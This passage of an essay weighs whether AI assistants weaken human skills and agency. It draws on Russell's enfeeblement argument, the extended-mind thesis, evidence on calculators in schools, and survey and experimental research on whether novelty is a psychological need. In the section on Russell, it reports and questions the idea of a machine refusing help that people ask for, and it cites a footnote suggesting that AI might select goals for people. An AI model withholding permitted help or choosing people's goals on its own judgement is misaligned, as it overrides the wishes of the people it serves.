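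*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI agents what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a pilot who has to take over when the autopilot disengages in a storm has no chance to practise on easier flights first.

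The table doesn't show this because it weights every task equally. If the 20 tasks after the help ends count double, practising first gives 45.25 points (7.25 + 2 × 19), while starting with help gives 43 (9.5 + 2 × 16.75). The person who started with help still learns everything, but learns it by failing at tasks that matter more, and in a real emergency there may be no time to learn.

### Whether learning can wait

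Outside emergencies, people can often put off learning without losing much. Anyone who regretted never learning to tie their shoelaces could learn in an afternoon. Shoelaces are therefore a poor example of the danger, although they illustrate the refusal well.

People who once had a skill may also be able to get it back. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill that the learner once had and stopped using. The remedy is simple in principle, since learners can go back to the practice that the AI replaced. The decay is also relatively easy to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. If the remedy works, deskilling resembles the third row of the table, except that people also have to relearn what they knew.

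Colonoscopists may have lost some skill through using AI. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) cites a study in which, after several months of routine AI use, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than before. The study was observational, and it doesn't show how quickly the doctors would recover with practice. Surveys are even weaker evidence of lasting damage. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, studies that compare heavier and lighter users at a single time can't establish that anyone's skills declined.

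The argument is stronger for people who never had the skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who use agents for unfamiliar work may never acquire the basic skills that expertise requires. A trainee doctor has supervisors, suitable cases and permission to be slow, but only for a few years. If an assistant does the difficult parts during those years, the doctor may not get another good opportunity to learn them. This is a plausible example of a window for learning that closes, but it closes because of how hospitals organise training, not because of anything permanent in the doctor's mind. A hospital could give the doctor another chance by paying for more training.

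### Whether people will still want to learn

Even when people have the chance to practice, they have to be willing to take it. In the 30-task example, a person doing the first task alone has a 50% chance of success, compared with 95% using the assistant. Working alone therefore lowers the chance of success by 45 percentage points on the first task, then by 40 on the second and 35 on the third as the person improves. Someone who thinks only about the current task will ask for help every time and never become as likely to succeed alone as with the assistant.

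*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a feedback loop in which people's abilities shrink, they depend on AI more, and their abilities shrink further. This loop requires that returning to unaided work get harder the longer people use AI. In the example, the person's unaided success rate stays at 50% however long they use the assistant, so there is no loop. If disuse lowered that rate to 30%, doing the first task alone would mean giving up 65 points instead of 45, and there would be a loop. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* proposes another way for people to get stuck, "the depletion of the bandwidth required to reclaim" the autonomy they have given up. This theory needs evidence that people who have relied on help become less willing to persist without it.

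Russell worries most about whether society as a whole will stay willing to learn. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. He argues that they did it because they had to, and that grades and Nobel Prizes grew out of that need. If machines did all the work, the need would disappear and the culture of learning might decay "very rapidly". He points to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures. Russell calls such a future a disaster and lists it alongside nuclear war and runaway climate change.

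Wiblin objected that many people already learn things that are no use in their jobs, and that AI could make education far more engaging. Russell answered that curiosity depends on circumstances, and that children raised by wolves don't write poetry or try to learn physics. But those children also grew up without language or human company, so they are weak evidence about people who lack only a practical reason to learn. Charles Darwin is a better comparison. His family was rich enough that he never needed a job, and he studied barnacles for eight years. Russell could reply that Darwin lived in a society that still admired learning because most people needed it. Nobody has observed a whole society without that need, so Russell's prediction is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one. He said he had no solution to the problem.

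### If the help never fails

If the assistant always works, the person in the example should use it for all 30 tasks, unless they value being able to do the tasks alone more than the 2.25 successes they would give up to learn. Russell's argument still holds in this case because he counts ability among the things people want. Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that giving up control for safety may be a natural bargain, like the one single cells made when they joined into larger organisms. They reply by asking who would have the right to accept the bargain for everyone and whether it could ever be safe. The second question is again about reliability. Neither question covers what people would lose if the bargain were safe and everyone accepted it.

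Russell's version therefore depends on what people want, which surely varies with the skill. A person might care a great deal about being able to follow an argument and not at all about being able to tie a bow. It also depends on whether people still want to keep a skill once they know what that requires. Most people would say they don't want to be feeble, but fewer would give up good help to avoid it.

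Wiblin found something "interestingly patronizing" in the shoelace example. Russell agreed that parents and children are the wrong model, since "we are not the children of the machines" and don't want to be. His machine wouldn't need a parent's authority to overrule a child's wishes, because it would refuse help only on the basis of what the person wants. A piano teacher who won't play a pupil's piece for him isn't treating him as a child, because he came to learn the piano. By the same reasoning, the machine should help someone with arthritis who wants to get their shoes on. It may struggle to tell people who want to learn from people who just want the task done, because both ask for help and Russell makes human behaviour the machine's ultimate source of information about preferences.

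This answer is harder for Mitelut and colleagues to give, because if AI systems may already have shaped what people want, a refusal can't rest on people's wishes alone. In a footnote, they suggest that AI systems that select goals for people might be safer, and better for people's well-being, than systems that pursue the goals people choose. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with a theory that defines agency partly as the ability to select one's own goals.

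## The view that tools free people to learn other things

Someone who has forgotten how to do long division on paper can still divide with a calculator, and she may have used the hours she saved to learn the violin. People who hold this view accept that help can weaken particular skills, but they argue that it doesn't leave people less capable overall, because a reliable tool lets them keep doing the old task while they learn something new.

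### Writing and memory

The complaint that tools weaken the mind is more than two thousand years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and promises King Thamus that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that inventors are not always the best judges of their own inventions, and predicts that people will become forgetful because they will stop practising their memory and trust what Plato calls "external characters which are no part of themselves".

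Thamus was partly right that writing weakens memory. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) quotes the psychologist Lauren Richmond as saying that once people have offloaded something they "almost kind of mentally delete it". A shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home does worse than one who planned to remember the items. Frankel also describes a 2018 study in which museum visitors who photographed objects remembered them less well.

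Still, few people would give up writing to get a better memory. We know about Thamus's complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Frankel mentions evidence that writing something down can help people remember it. Writing also lets people do things that are very hard to do from memory, such as comparing two long arguments line by line. Greek and Roman readers kept notebooks of things they had read and heard, which they reread and thought about later.

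Writing turned out well, but that doesn't guarantee that every later tool will. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for an experiment with college students, lists similar worries about calculators, search engines and social media. These tools do different kinds of work, so the effects of each need to be studied separately.

### Otto's notebook

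In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of that person's thinking. They disagree with Thamus, who assumed that marks on a page are no part of the person who reads them.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They cite an estimate that turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers conclude that turning shapes on the screen is part of these players' thinking.

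Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

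If Clark and Chalmers are right, people can lose an inner skill and still be able to do the task it served. Otto can't remember the museum's address, but he can find the museum by checking his notebook. The argument also casts doubt on tests of unassisted performance. Clark and Chalmers point out that a person who thinks with a tool will do worse without it, just as they would without part of their brain. Testing Otto without his notebook would not show how well he copes with daily life.

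A notebook may be easier to lose than a memory, but Clark and Chalmers answer that brains fail too, when people are asleep or drunk, and that a tool only has to be there when its owner needs it. In the example of the 30 tasks, using help throughout was also the best choice as long as the help never stopped. Online services may not be that reliable, and Clark told Frankel he worried that people who extend their minds into them become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

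In a critical discussion of the argument, the philosopher Brie Gertler calls the claim about Otto's beliefs the more contentious part. Defenders of AI assistance may not need that claim, because for skills it could be enough that a calculator someone always carries can be part of how she works things out.

Memory also does more than store facts. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) argues that what people already know helps them make sense of new information. If Inga hears that the police have closed 53rd Street, she may realise at once that she will have trouble getting to the museum. Otto won't make the connection unless he happens to check his notebook.

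### Whether a chatbot qualifies

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he wrote it down because he had accepted it as true. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably lack several of these features, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Far more people would fit that exception today.

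A chatbot could have the first two features for someone who uses it constantly. It usually lacks the last, since people often ask it for things they have never known, as the woman with the quiz did. Automatic trust conflicts with Clark's advice in Frankel's article, which is to treat generative AI as a colleague whose ideas are sometimes great and sometimes wildly wrong. Anyone who follows this advice won't trust the chatbot as Otto trusts his notebook, and will need enough knowledge of their own to spot the bad ideas. This is the safest way to use a chatbot, but it also makes the chatbot less like a part of the user's mind.

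Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, return to Inga and imagine that she uses a notebook while keeping her memory. They see no reason why her memory should stop the notebook from being part of her thinking. Likewise, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still use pen and paper. The extended mind argument therefore gives people no reason to give up a skill, and implies only that losing one may matter less than it seems.

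Smart and colleagues also built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether this library counts as part of the chatbot's mind and concluded that it probably doesn't. In the usual examples, a person starts the process and then acts on the result, as Otto does when he wants to see an exhibition. A separate app runs Digital Andy's searches and passes it the results, so the chatbot does not start the process itself. A footnote adds that the three philosophers disagree about how much this matters. If it does matter, even a useful assistant would be a poor candidate for being part of its user's mind if it chose its own questions and acted on the answers.

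### Time for other things

A tool can save time whether or not it counts as part of the mind. Suppose each of the 30 tasks takes an hour alone and ten minutes with the assistant. Someone who uses help throughout saves 25 hours. The earlier comparison counted only successes, so it gave the saved hours no value. If she spends them practising the violin, she can still expect 28.5 successes and will also have begun to learn a second skill.

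But she could also spend the 25 hours on 150 more tasks with the assistant, getting a lot done but learning nothing. Or she could hand the next skill to the assistant too. "Offloading begets offloading," Clark told Frankel, though he said only that this can happen. A calculator leaves its owner plenty of other things to learn, but an assistant can help with nearly everything, so the time it saves turns into learning only if people decide to do some things without it.

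### Cheap answers and harder questions

People tend to ask a question when the answer seems worth the effort of finding it. Someone willing to spend five minutes on a question won't ask it if the answer requires a twenty-minute trip to the library, but will if finding out takes a minute.

Quick answers can also lead people to questions they would not otherwise have thought of. Once the woman with the quiz knows that the answer is the violin, she may wonder how a wooden box can sound like a voice. She could then ask what makes one vowel sound different from another, and whether anyone has looked for the same differences in the sound of a violin. She could get all four answers in four minutes if each took a minute, but at twenty minutes each they would take 80, and she would probably give up before the last one.

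Loewenstein's account of curiosity fits this argument, since he thought that a little knowledge makes people want to know much more. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* similarly suggests that an AI system's response may lead a student to ask a new question or reconsider an assumption. Even someone who values searching for its own sake might prefer to have the assistant, because she would sooner reach questions that nobody can yet answer for her. That advantage will shrink as assistants learn to answer harder questions.

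When answers are easier to get, people can ask more questions, but that doesn't make them want to. Whether easy answers raise or lower curiosity is a question for experiments. People also have to understand each answer well enough to see what to ask next. The argument works best for people who are already curious and who think about what they are told.

### Choosing what not to learn

Nobody has time to learn everything, so directing one's own life includes deciding what to leave to others. A woman who pays an accountant to do her taxes so she can practise the violin is acting on her own priorities. Insisting that she learn tax law to develop her abilities would replace her priorities with someone else's. Clark and Chalmers even allow that an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person relies on and trusts them enough.

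This defence covers only the skills that people choose to give up. The woman knew roughly what she was giving up when she hired her accountant, but people can also lose a skill through many small requests for help, as described in the enfeeblement argument.

It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the tool made a choice. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. A man who accepts a chatbot's suggestions as he writes may end up arguing for something he hadn't planned to say, in which case he has perhaps handed over some of the decisions as well as some of the typing.

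Delegating to a machine may also affect other people differently than delegating to a person does. In a forum discussion that touched on AI for the board game Go, Vazquez Nunez welcomed notes and flashcards as extensions of the mind but saw a meaningful difference in Go AI, because most delegation used to be between humans. This might matter partly because an accountant has to learn tax law, so somebody still knows it when her clients forget it. If everyone left their taxes to a machine, there might be nobody left who could check the result, even if each person's choice was sensible.

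### Skills and basic abilities

All three arguments assume that people who let one skill go can still learn others. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give some grounds for thinking so in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short article by psychologists in Canada and the United States. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people use in every skill. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so Cash and colleagues expect people who hand the work over entirely to lose the skills involved or never acquire them. They expect much the same for knowledge, but think the basic abilities may be more resilient.

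Some evidence for this view comes from research on cognitive training. Practising memory or attention tasks makes people better at those tasks but seldom improves their thinking in general. One review concluded that training mostly changes how efficiently people use their mental resources, not how much they have. If practice can hardly increase working memory, perhaps it won't shrink much without practice.

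This doesn't strictly follow. Eating more won't make a well-fed child much taller, but starvation may leave a child shorter. Cash and colleagues themselves point to schooling as an exception, because it seems to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open whether offloading to AI for decades, or in early childhood, could have a similar effect. Their article contains no new data, so its claim about basic abilities is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

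The distinction between skills and basic abilities is also less reassuring about learning to learn. Harlow's monkeys got better at new problems by practising on hundreds of old ones, so their achievement looks more like a skill than a basic ability. People might therefore keep their working memory and still get worse at learning new things. Cash and colleagues also leave open whether AI changes people's disposition to think.

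### What a calculator leaves to do

The main reply to this view is that earlier tools took over a single operation, while a chatbot can take over the reasoning. Suppose 130 pupils are going on a trip in buses that seat 42. A pupil with a calculator still has to see that the problem calls for division, enter 130 ÷ 42, and realise that the result, about 3.1, means the school needs four buses. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question and copy out the answer.

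Teachers have defended calculators on these grounds. In The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up?*, Henry Kepner, then president of an American association of mathematics teachers, says that students use the calculator after they have made "the strategic decision" about what to do with the numbers. He adds that messy arithmetic can distract students so much that they have forgotten the question by the time they get an answer.

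Research mostly supports the use of calculators in schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* reports that calculators can improve pupils' calculation and problem-solving, provided that teachers also teach mental methods. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching*, which summarises the same research, recommends that primary school pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary school pupils have access to them more often so that they learn when not to use them.

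Pupils who use calculators also seem to do well without them. The Chartered College of Teaching's *The calculator in maths curriculum* quotes Anne Watson of Oxford University, who says that students who regularly use calculators in lessons score as high or higher in tests without them. Better teaching in the classes that use calculators could explain some of that difference. Much less evidence exists on whether pupils keep their skills for long or can apply them to other kinds of problem.

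These results show that a tool can do some of learners' work without weakening them. But the pupils who benefited were also learning to calculate in their heads, and their teachers helped decide when they used the calculator. The equivalent with a chatbot would be to keep practising the reasoning without it, but a pupil doing homework alone has no teacher to insist on that.

The comparison with calculators is unfair to chatbots in one respect, because a chatbot can show its working and answer questions about it. Critics of calculators complain of "black box thinking", in which pupils rely on an answer without seeing how to get it. Cash and colleagues describe a student who could have an AI system submit the answer, review its solution, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. In the bus problem, a hint to think about the pupils left over after three full buses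 would leave the person solving it more to do than a calculator does. But beginners give up the most when they work alone, as the 30 tasks showed, so the pupils who most need the practice may find it hardest to ask for only a hint.

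## Whether novelty is a need or only a preference

The defence of choosing what not to learn works best if novelty is only a preference. Going without it would then disappoint people who like new experiences, but someone who doesn't care for them would lose nothing by leaving them to a machine. If novelty is a need, a life without it harms even people who are content with that life, just as an eighteenth-century sailor who disliked lemons could still get scurvy from a lack of vitamin C.

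Whether people need novelty is a question about how they function, so the answer wouldn't settle whether novelty is valuable for its own sake. Peer could be wasting his life carving table legs even if he stayed in perfect mental health.

### The criteria for a basic need

Most research on this question uses self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory uses "need" to mean a "psychological nutrient", which is narrower than the everyday sense in which children say they need a toy and adults say they need a holiday (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020, *Basic psychological need theory*). It recognises three needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence of being effective, and relatedness of being close to others and mattering to them.

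Researchers identified these three needs partly through experiments. Telling people they had done well made them more interested in an activity, while rewarding them for something they already enjoyed could make them less interested, presumably because they felt controlled. Researchers added relatedness because it helped explain why people accept dull activities as their own goals, which they do more readily when they feel connected to whoever encourages them.

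The list is open to additions, but a new candidate has to meet five basic criteria:

1. It concerns psychological rather than physical functioning.
2. It is essential. Satisfying it contributes to growth and well-being, and frustrating it predicts problems such as distress and mental illness.
3. It is inherent, meaning that it evolved as part of human nature.
4. It is distinct from the other needs and doesn't arise only when one of them is frustrated.
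5. It is universal, whatever a person's age, culture or personality, and however much the person wants it.

Vansteenkiste and colleagues add four characteristics of a need. It affects many parts of life, shows up in specific experiences, makes people look for ways to satisfy it, and helps explain why some surroundings are better for people than others.

These criteria exclude many things that people badly want. The theory treats the desire for security as a reaction to other frustrated needs, because people tend to want security when others have controlled or neglected them. Similarly, someone who wants power may feel they lack autonomy and be trying to make up for it.

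### Surveys in Spain

*Understanding the Need for Novelty from the Perspective of Self-Determination Theory* (González-Cutre, Sicilia and colleagues, 2016) proposed novelty as a fourth need. It defined this as the need to experience something a person has not experienced before or that departs from everyday routine. The researchers wrote a scale of six statements, such as "I feel I do novel things", to measure how far people's lives satisfied the need.

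In southeast Spain, 399 adults completed the novelty scale and answered questions about the three accepted needs and life satisfaction. The accepted needs together explained 29.4% of the variation in life satisfaction, and adding novelty raised this to 31.2%. The standardised effect of novelty was 0.17. This means that among people with the same scores on the other needs, those who scored one standard deviation higher on novelty would on average score 0.17 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction.

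The second survey covered 1,035 secondary school students and their physical education classes. The outcome was intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable or interesting. The effect of novelty was 0.22, and including novelty raised the share of the differences in motivation explained from 58.6% to 60%.

Gains of less than two percentage points are small, but relatedness, which the theory already accepts as a need, had no reliable effect of its own in either survey. A strict version of this test would therefore remove relatedness from the list of needs. The needs overlap so much that none of them can easily add much once the others are included.

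An earlier study was less favourable to novelty. Sheldon and colleagues tested ten candidate needs in 2001 by asking people about satisfying events. One candidate combined pleasure with stimulation and included two statements about new sensations and activities. It ranked just below self-esteem and the three accepted needs, but it didn't independently explain how people felt.

González-Cutre, Romero-Elías and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the need for novelty as a candidate need*, then ran two more surveys. The first asked 303 adults about physical exercise and found small effects of novelty on motivation and vitality (feeling alive and full of energy). The second asked 598 adults about their lives in general and also measured frustration of the need for novelty, with statements such as "What I do is repetitive" and "I feel monotony". The table gives the standardised effects from the second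 survey. Each cell shows the effect of having the need satisfied, then the effect of having it frustrated. Numbers in brackets are too close to zero to be reliable.

| Need | Vitality | Life satisfaction | Meaning in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.30 / (−0.05) | 0.39 / (−0.07) | 0.28 / −0.13 |
| Competence | 0.19 / −0.34 | 0.10 / −0.32 | 0.13 / −0.20 |
| Relatedness | (−0.01) / (0.06) | 0.14 / −0.10 | 0.09 / (−0.03) |
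| Novelty | 0.33 / −0.33 | 0.14 / −0.18 | 0.18 / −0.16 |

Novelty is as strongly linked to the measures here as the accepted needs are, and more strongly linked to most of them than relatedness is. Its strongest link is with vitality, which makes sense if new experiences are exciting.

The survey also tested whether novelty matters to people who don't want it. Participants rated how important novelty was to them, and these ratings made no reliable difference to the results, as one would expect if novelty is a need. However, the average rating was 3.96 out of 5, so the sample probably included few people who didn't care about novelty.

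The link between novelty and well-being was stronger in people who were more open to experience, though it remained among the least open. People who score high on openness agree with statements such as "I prefer novelty to routine". González-Cutre and colleagues concluded that novelty didn't completely meet the requirement that a need be universal. They found a similar pattern for autonomy, competence and relatedness, so either all four fall short of that requirement or the theory has to allow a need to matter more to some people than to others.

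### What questionnaires can establish

All four surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether novelty leads to vitality or the reverse. An energetic person is more likely than an exhausted one to take up rock climbing or visit a new city. Someone in a good mood may also give more positive answers to every question, which would make novelty and vitality correlate even if neither affected the other.

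The surveys also didn't ask about anxiety, exhaustion or depression, which González-Cutre and colleagues call a limitation. It is a serious one, because a need differs from a preference in that frustrating it causes harm. People who found their lives monotonous did report less energy, satisfaction and meaning, but anyone who misses something they like may be a little less satisfied with life, so lower satisfaction alone doesn't show that novelty is a need.

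A lack of novelty is also hard to tell from a lack of autonomy. In the survey of 598 adults, the two kinds of frustration had a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Treating them as one thing fitted the answers less well, so people do seem to distinguish them. But in the school survey, including novelty in the analysis reduced the effect of autonomy on intrinsic motivation from 0.16 to −0.04. The exercise survey showed a similar change.

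A warehouse worker whose supervisor dictates every movement would probably agree both that his work is monotonous and that he has no choice about it. If he dreams of doing something new, he may want novelty, or he may just want to get away from the supervisor. A questionnaire can show that he uses different words for the two complaints, but not whether he would still crave novelty if he were free. The requirement of distinctness depends on whether he would.

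Another problem is how the questionnaires define novelty. When writing the novelty scale, González-Cutre and colleagues dropped statements such as "I think I learn something new every day" because these overlapped with competence. They then removed a statement about learning interesting new skills from the competence scale used with the adults because it overlapped with novelty. These changes removed most of the questions about learning from both scales, although one about discovering new things remained.

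So the scale mainly measures novelty in the loose sense. The 2019 article's examples of everyday novelty include watching a new television series and trying a new restaurant. If people need this kind of novelty, a machine could supply it endlessly without teaching them anything. The surveys therefore offer little support for the claim that people need to learn or discover things, which was the subject of the argument about Peer's table legs.

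People may not need novelty if they have variety. González-Cutre and colleagues distinguish the two with the example of someone at a gym who alternates between machines she already knows, so her exercise is varied but not new. She would probably disagree that her exercise is repetitive, so the statements about monotony can't be used to determine whether she would miss novelty or variety.

Surveys are better suited to testing whether a link holds across countries and personalities, if researchers question enough different people. The four surveys were all in Spain, and 70% of the 598 adults had been to university. A 2018 study by Birdsell found similar correlations among Japanese students in English classes, including a negative one between frustrated novelty and satisfaction. That is encouraging, but two countries are far from enough to show that the link is universal. Surveys of adults also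 can't show that a need evolved, however many people they include, because adults learn from their culture what to enjoy.

### A fourth need or an optional extra

In 2020, Bagheri and Milyavskaya proposed a broader need that combines novelty with variety. Woolfe (2024) reports in *Driven by the Unfamiliar*, a blog post about this research, that their three studies found that novelty and variety improve well-being, that their absence reduces it, that they affect people regardless of age or taste for novelty, and that they benefit most areas of life.

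The theory's leading researchers have been more cautious. In their 2025 introduction to a special issue on self-determination theory, Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan accept that there is initial evidence that novelty has benefits beyond those of the other needs, but they write that it "remains to be seen" whether it has them in general or only in particular settings. Ryan co-founded the theory, so his view matters to whether the list of needs will grow, although the founders could also be slow to change a list that has worked well for them for decades.

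Howard and colleagues suggest that benevolence, the sense of doing good for others, makes people feel better, but that people with no opportunity to be benevolent may be no worse off. Researchers call this an enhancement need. Novelty could be one too, in which case a new experience would improve an ordinary week, but a dull week would do no harm. The negative effects of monotony in the Spanish data count somewhat against this, but they don't rule it out because the data include no measures of distress.

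Howard and colleagues recommend using necessary condition analysis on survey data to test the accepted needs. Ordinary regression shows whether people with more novelty are happier on average, while necessary condition analysis tests whether people can do very well with hardly any. If many people do, novelty can't be essential to doing well, even if it helps most people. Olafsen and Marescaux applied the method to employees and found that autonomy was generally necessary for well-being at work, but relatedness was not consistently necessary.

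Researchers could try this method on novelty without collecting new data, because González-Cutre and colleagues put the answers from their 2019 surveys online. The method couldn't establish causation, but a contented person with a monotonous life would be good evidence against a universal need.

### What people choose when nobody tells them to learn

Questionnaires depend on what people say about themselves, but researchers can also watch what people do, since a need should make them look for ways to satisfy it. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people seek out learning when it earns them nothing, in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*.

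Researchers recruited 400 people online and analysed the choices of 382. Each participant could play four guessing games, each about a different family of cartoon monsters. Participants saw a monster and two foods, guessed which food it liked, and saw the answer immediately. In the easiest game, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined what they ate. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable game, the combination of two features determined what they ate. In the fourth game, the computer picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

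After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, participants played 250 more, choosing which game to play each time. Everyone received a dollar regardless of how well they did. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to play whatever they liked. The table shows how the two groups divided their 250 rounds.

| Game | Free to play anything | Told to learn |
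|---|---|---|
| One feature, which matters | 33% | 21% |
| Two features, one of which matters | 21% | 19% |
| Two features, both of which matter | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

People who were free to play anything leaned towards the easiest game. That isn't what one would expect if everybody had a strong need to learn, since the easiest game soon has nothing left to teach. But the average conceals large differences. Of the 186, 52 mastered all three learnable games, or 28%, although nobody had asked them to and it earned them nothing. Among those told to learn, 88 of 196 did, or 45%. (The article's text gives 30% and 37%, but its own counts show that these are the shares who mastered exactly two games, with the groups swapped.)

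The people told to learn also spent more than a third of their rounds on the random game. They had been getting more answers wrong in that game than in any other, so practising it was reasonable if they believed every game had a rule. Those who failed to master all three games tended to have chosen games that were too hard, while those who failed in the other group tended to have chosen games that were too easy.

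To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's behaviour:

appeal of a game = *a* × recent success + *b* × learning progress.

Recent success is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds of that game, and learning progress compares the earlier of those rounds with the later ones. The weights *a* and *b* differ from person to person. People with a negative *a* favor games they often get wrong, and those with a positive *b* favor games at which they are improving.

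The researchers compared versions of the formula using a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra term, so lower is better. Choosing at random would score 693, while the formula with both terms averaged 492. It scored better than the versions with only one term for 74% of the people who were free to play anything and 71% of those told to learn. So learning progress helped to predict choices in both groups.

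Following learning progress also seemed to help. Of the people who mainly preferred games at which they were improving, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly preferred games they got wrong. The second group did worse because many of them kept returning to the random game. But the researchers grouped people by how they had played, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

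These results show that people are sensitive to learning progress, but not that they are attracted to it. In the group without a learning goal, the weight on learning progress, *b*, averaged only 0.08 on the scale the researchers used to compare people, with a standard deviation of 0.64. With an average so close to zero and a spread that wide, many people must have had negative weights, meaning that they tended to leave a game while they were improving at it. If the need to make progress were universal, nearly everyone should have had a positive weight.

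However, an hour of guessing what monsters eat is weak evidence of how people live. Some participants may have done the easiest task to earn their dollar because they were more curious about other things. The experiment also didn't let anyone stop early or measure whether people who learned more felt better afterwards. It shows that a substantial minority will teach themselves something useless when they could do something easier, which a preference would explain as well as a need.

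### The pull of the familiar

Familiar things attract people too. People often come to like a tune or a face more just because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In the monster experiment, participants tended to go back to games they had already played. Ten and colleagues left familiarity out of their main formula because including it would have been circular. A game becomes familiar when someone keeps choosing it, so familiarity can't by itself explain why they chose it.

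People can need novelty and still like familiar things, just as they need food and still stop eating when they are full. A traveller who has spent two weeks in strange cities may long for her own kitchen because she has had plenty of novelty. People also like familiar activities because they can use skills they already have. González-Cutre and colleagues suggest mixing new activities with familiar ones, so that people can feel competent at the familiar ones while they get used to the new ones.

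If people do need novelty, nobody knows how much they need. In *The need for novelty in the field of physical activity and sport*, which looks back on a decade of research, González-Cutre writes that the proposed need still has to be tested more deeply in other settings, and that researchers have yet to find the "optimal dose".

### Taking novelty away

The most direct test of whether novelty is a need would be to deprive people of it and see what happens. People in prisons, hospital wards and polar research stations already experience something like this, but they also lack other things, such as freedom, health, sunlight and company. An experiment would have to remove novelty without reducing autonomy, competence or relatedness.

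Suppose volunteers spend several weeks living in one of three ways. Everyone keeps their friends, does work of the same difficulty, and chooses each morning among several meals, walks and tasks. In the first group, the options never change and each person settles into the same few. The second group has equally familiar options but must rotate through them. The third group gets a few new options every day. Everyone rates how much they value novelty before starting, and researchers measure their distress and vitality throughout.

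If novelty is a need, the two groups without new options should become more distressed than the group with them, and this should include people who said they preferred routine. If it is a preference, only people who like new things should mind going without them. If it is an enhancement need, the group with new options should feel better than usual, but the others should not feel worse. If people need only variety, the group that rotates through familiar options should do as well as the group with new ones. Requiring people to rotate takes away some of their freedom, so the researchers would also have to check that no group felt more controlled than the others.

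Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in societies that admire routine and tradition as well as in those that admire originality. People who score low on openness might be especially willing to volunteer for weeks of sameness, while those most likely to suffer from it would stay away, so researchers would need to recruit both groups deliberately and report their results separately.

It would also be hard to deprive volunteers of novelty completely. Sansone and colleagues found in 1992 that people doing routine tasks look for new ways of doing them to stay interested, so volunteers on the same walk every day might start identifying birds. That would be some evidence that novelty is a need, since a need should make people look for ways to satisfy it, but it would also make the deprivation milder than the researchers intended.

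If volunteers spent a month without novelty and came to no harm, that would not show that novelty is only a preference, because a year without it might still harm them. People need vitamin C, yet sailors could go for weeks without it before they had any symptoms.

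## Whether a predictable life is a loss of agency

An assistant could take novelty away from people without anyone intending it. If it learns what a person likes and supplies it before they start looking, they may stop coming across anything else. An assistant that could foresee every want might leave its user nothing to discover or decide.

This worry assumes that people want more than a predictable life. One influential theory of the brain seems to imply that they don't.

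### The dark room

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register and works to reduce the errors in its predictions. A woman who expects to see her cat but sees a computer screen can reduce the error by changing her prediction, which on this theory is perception, or by turning her head until the cat comes into view, which is action.

People leave dark, silent rooms as soon as they can. If brains only tried to minimize prediction error, people should love these rooms, because nothing happens there that they could fail to predict. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist is Karl Friston, who developed much of the theory's mathematics. The philosopher is Andy Clark, who helped invent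 the example of Otto and his notebook.

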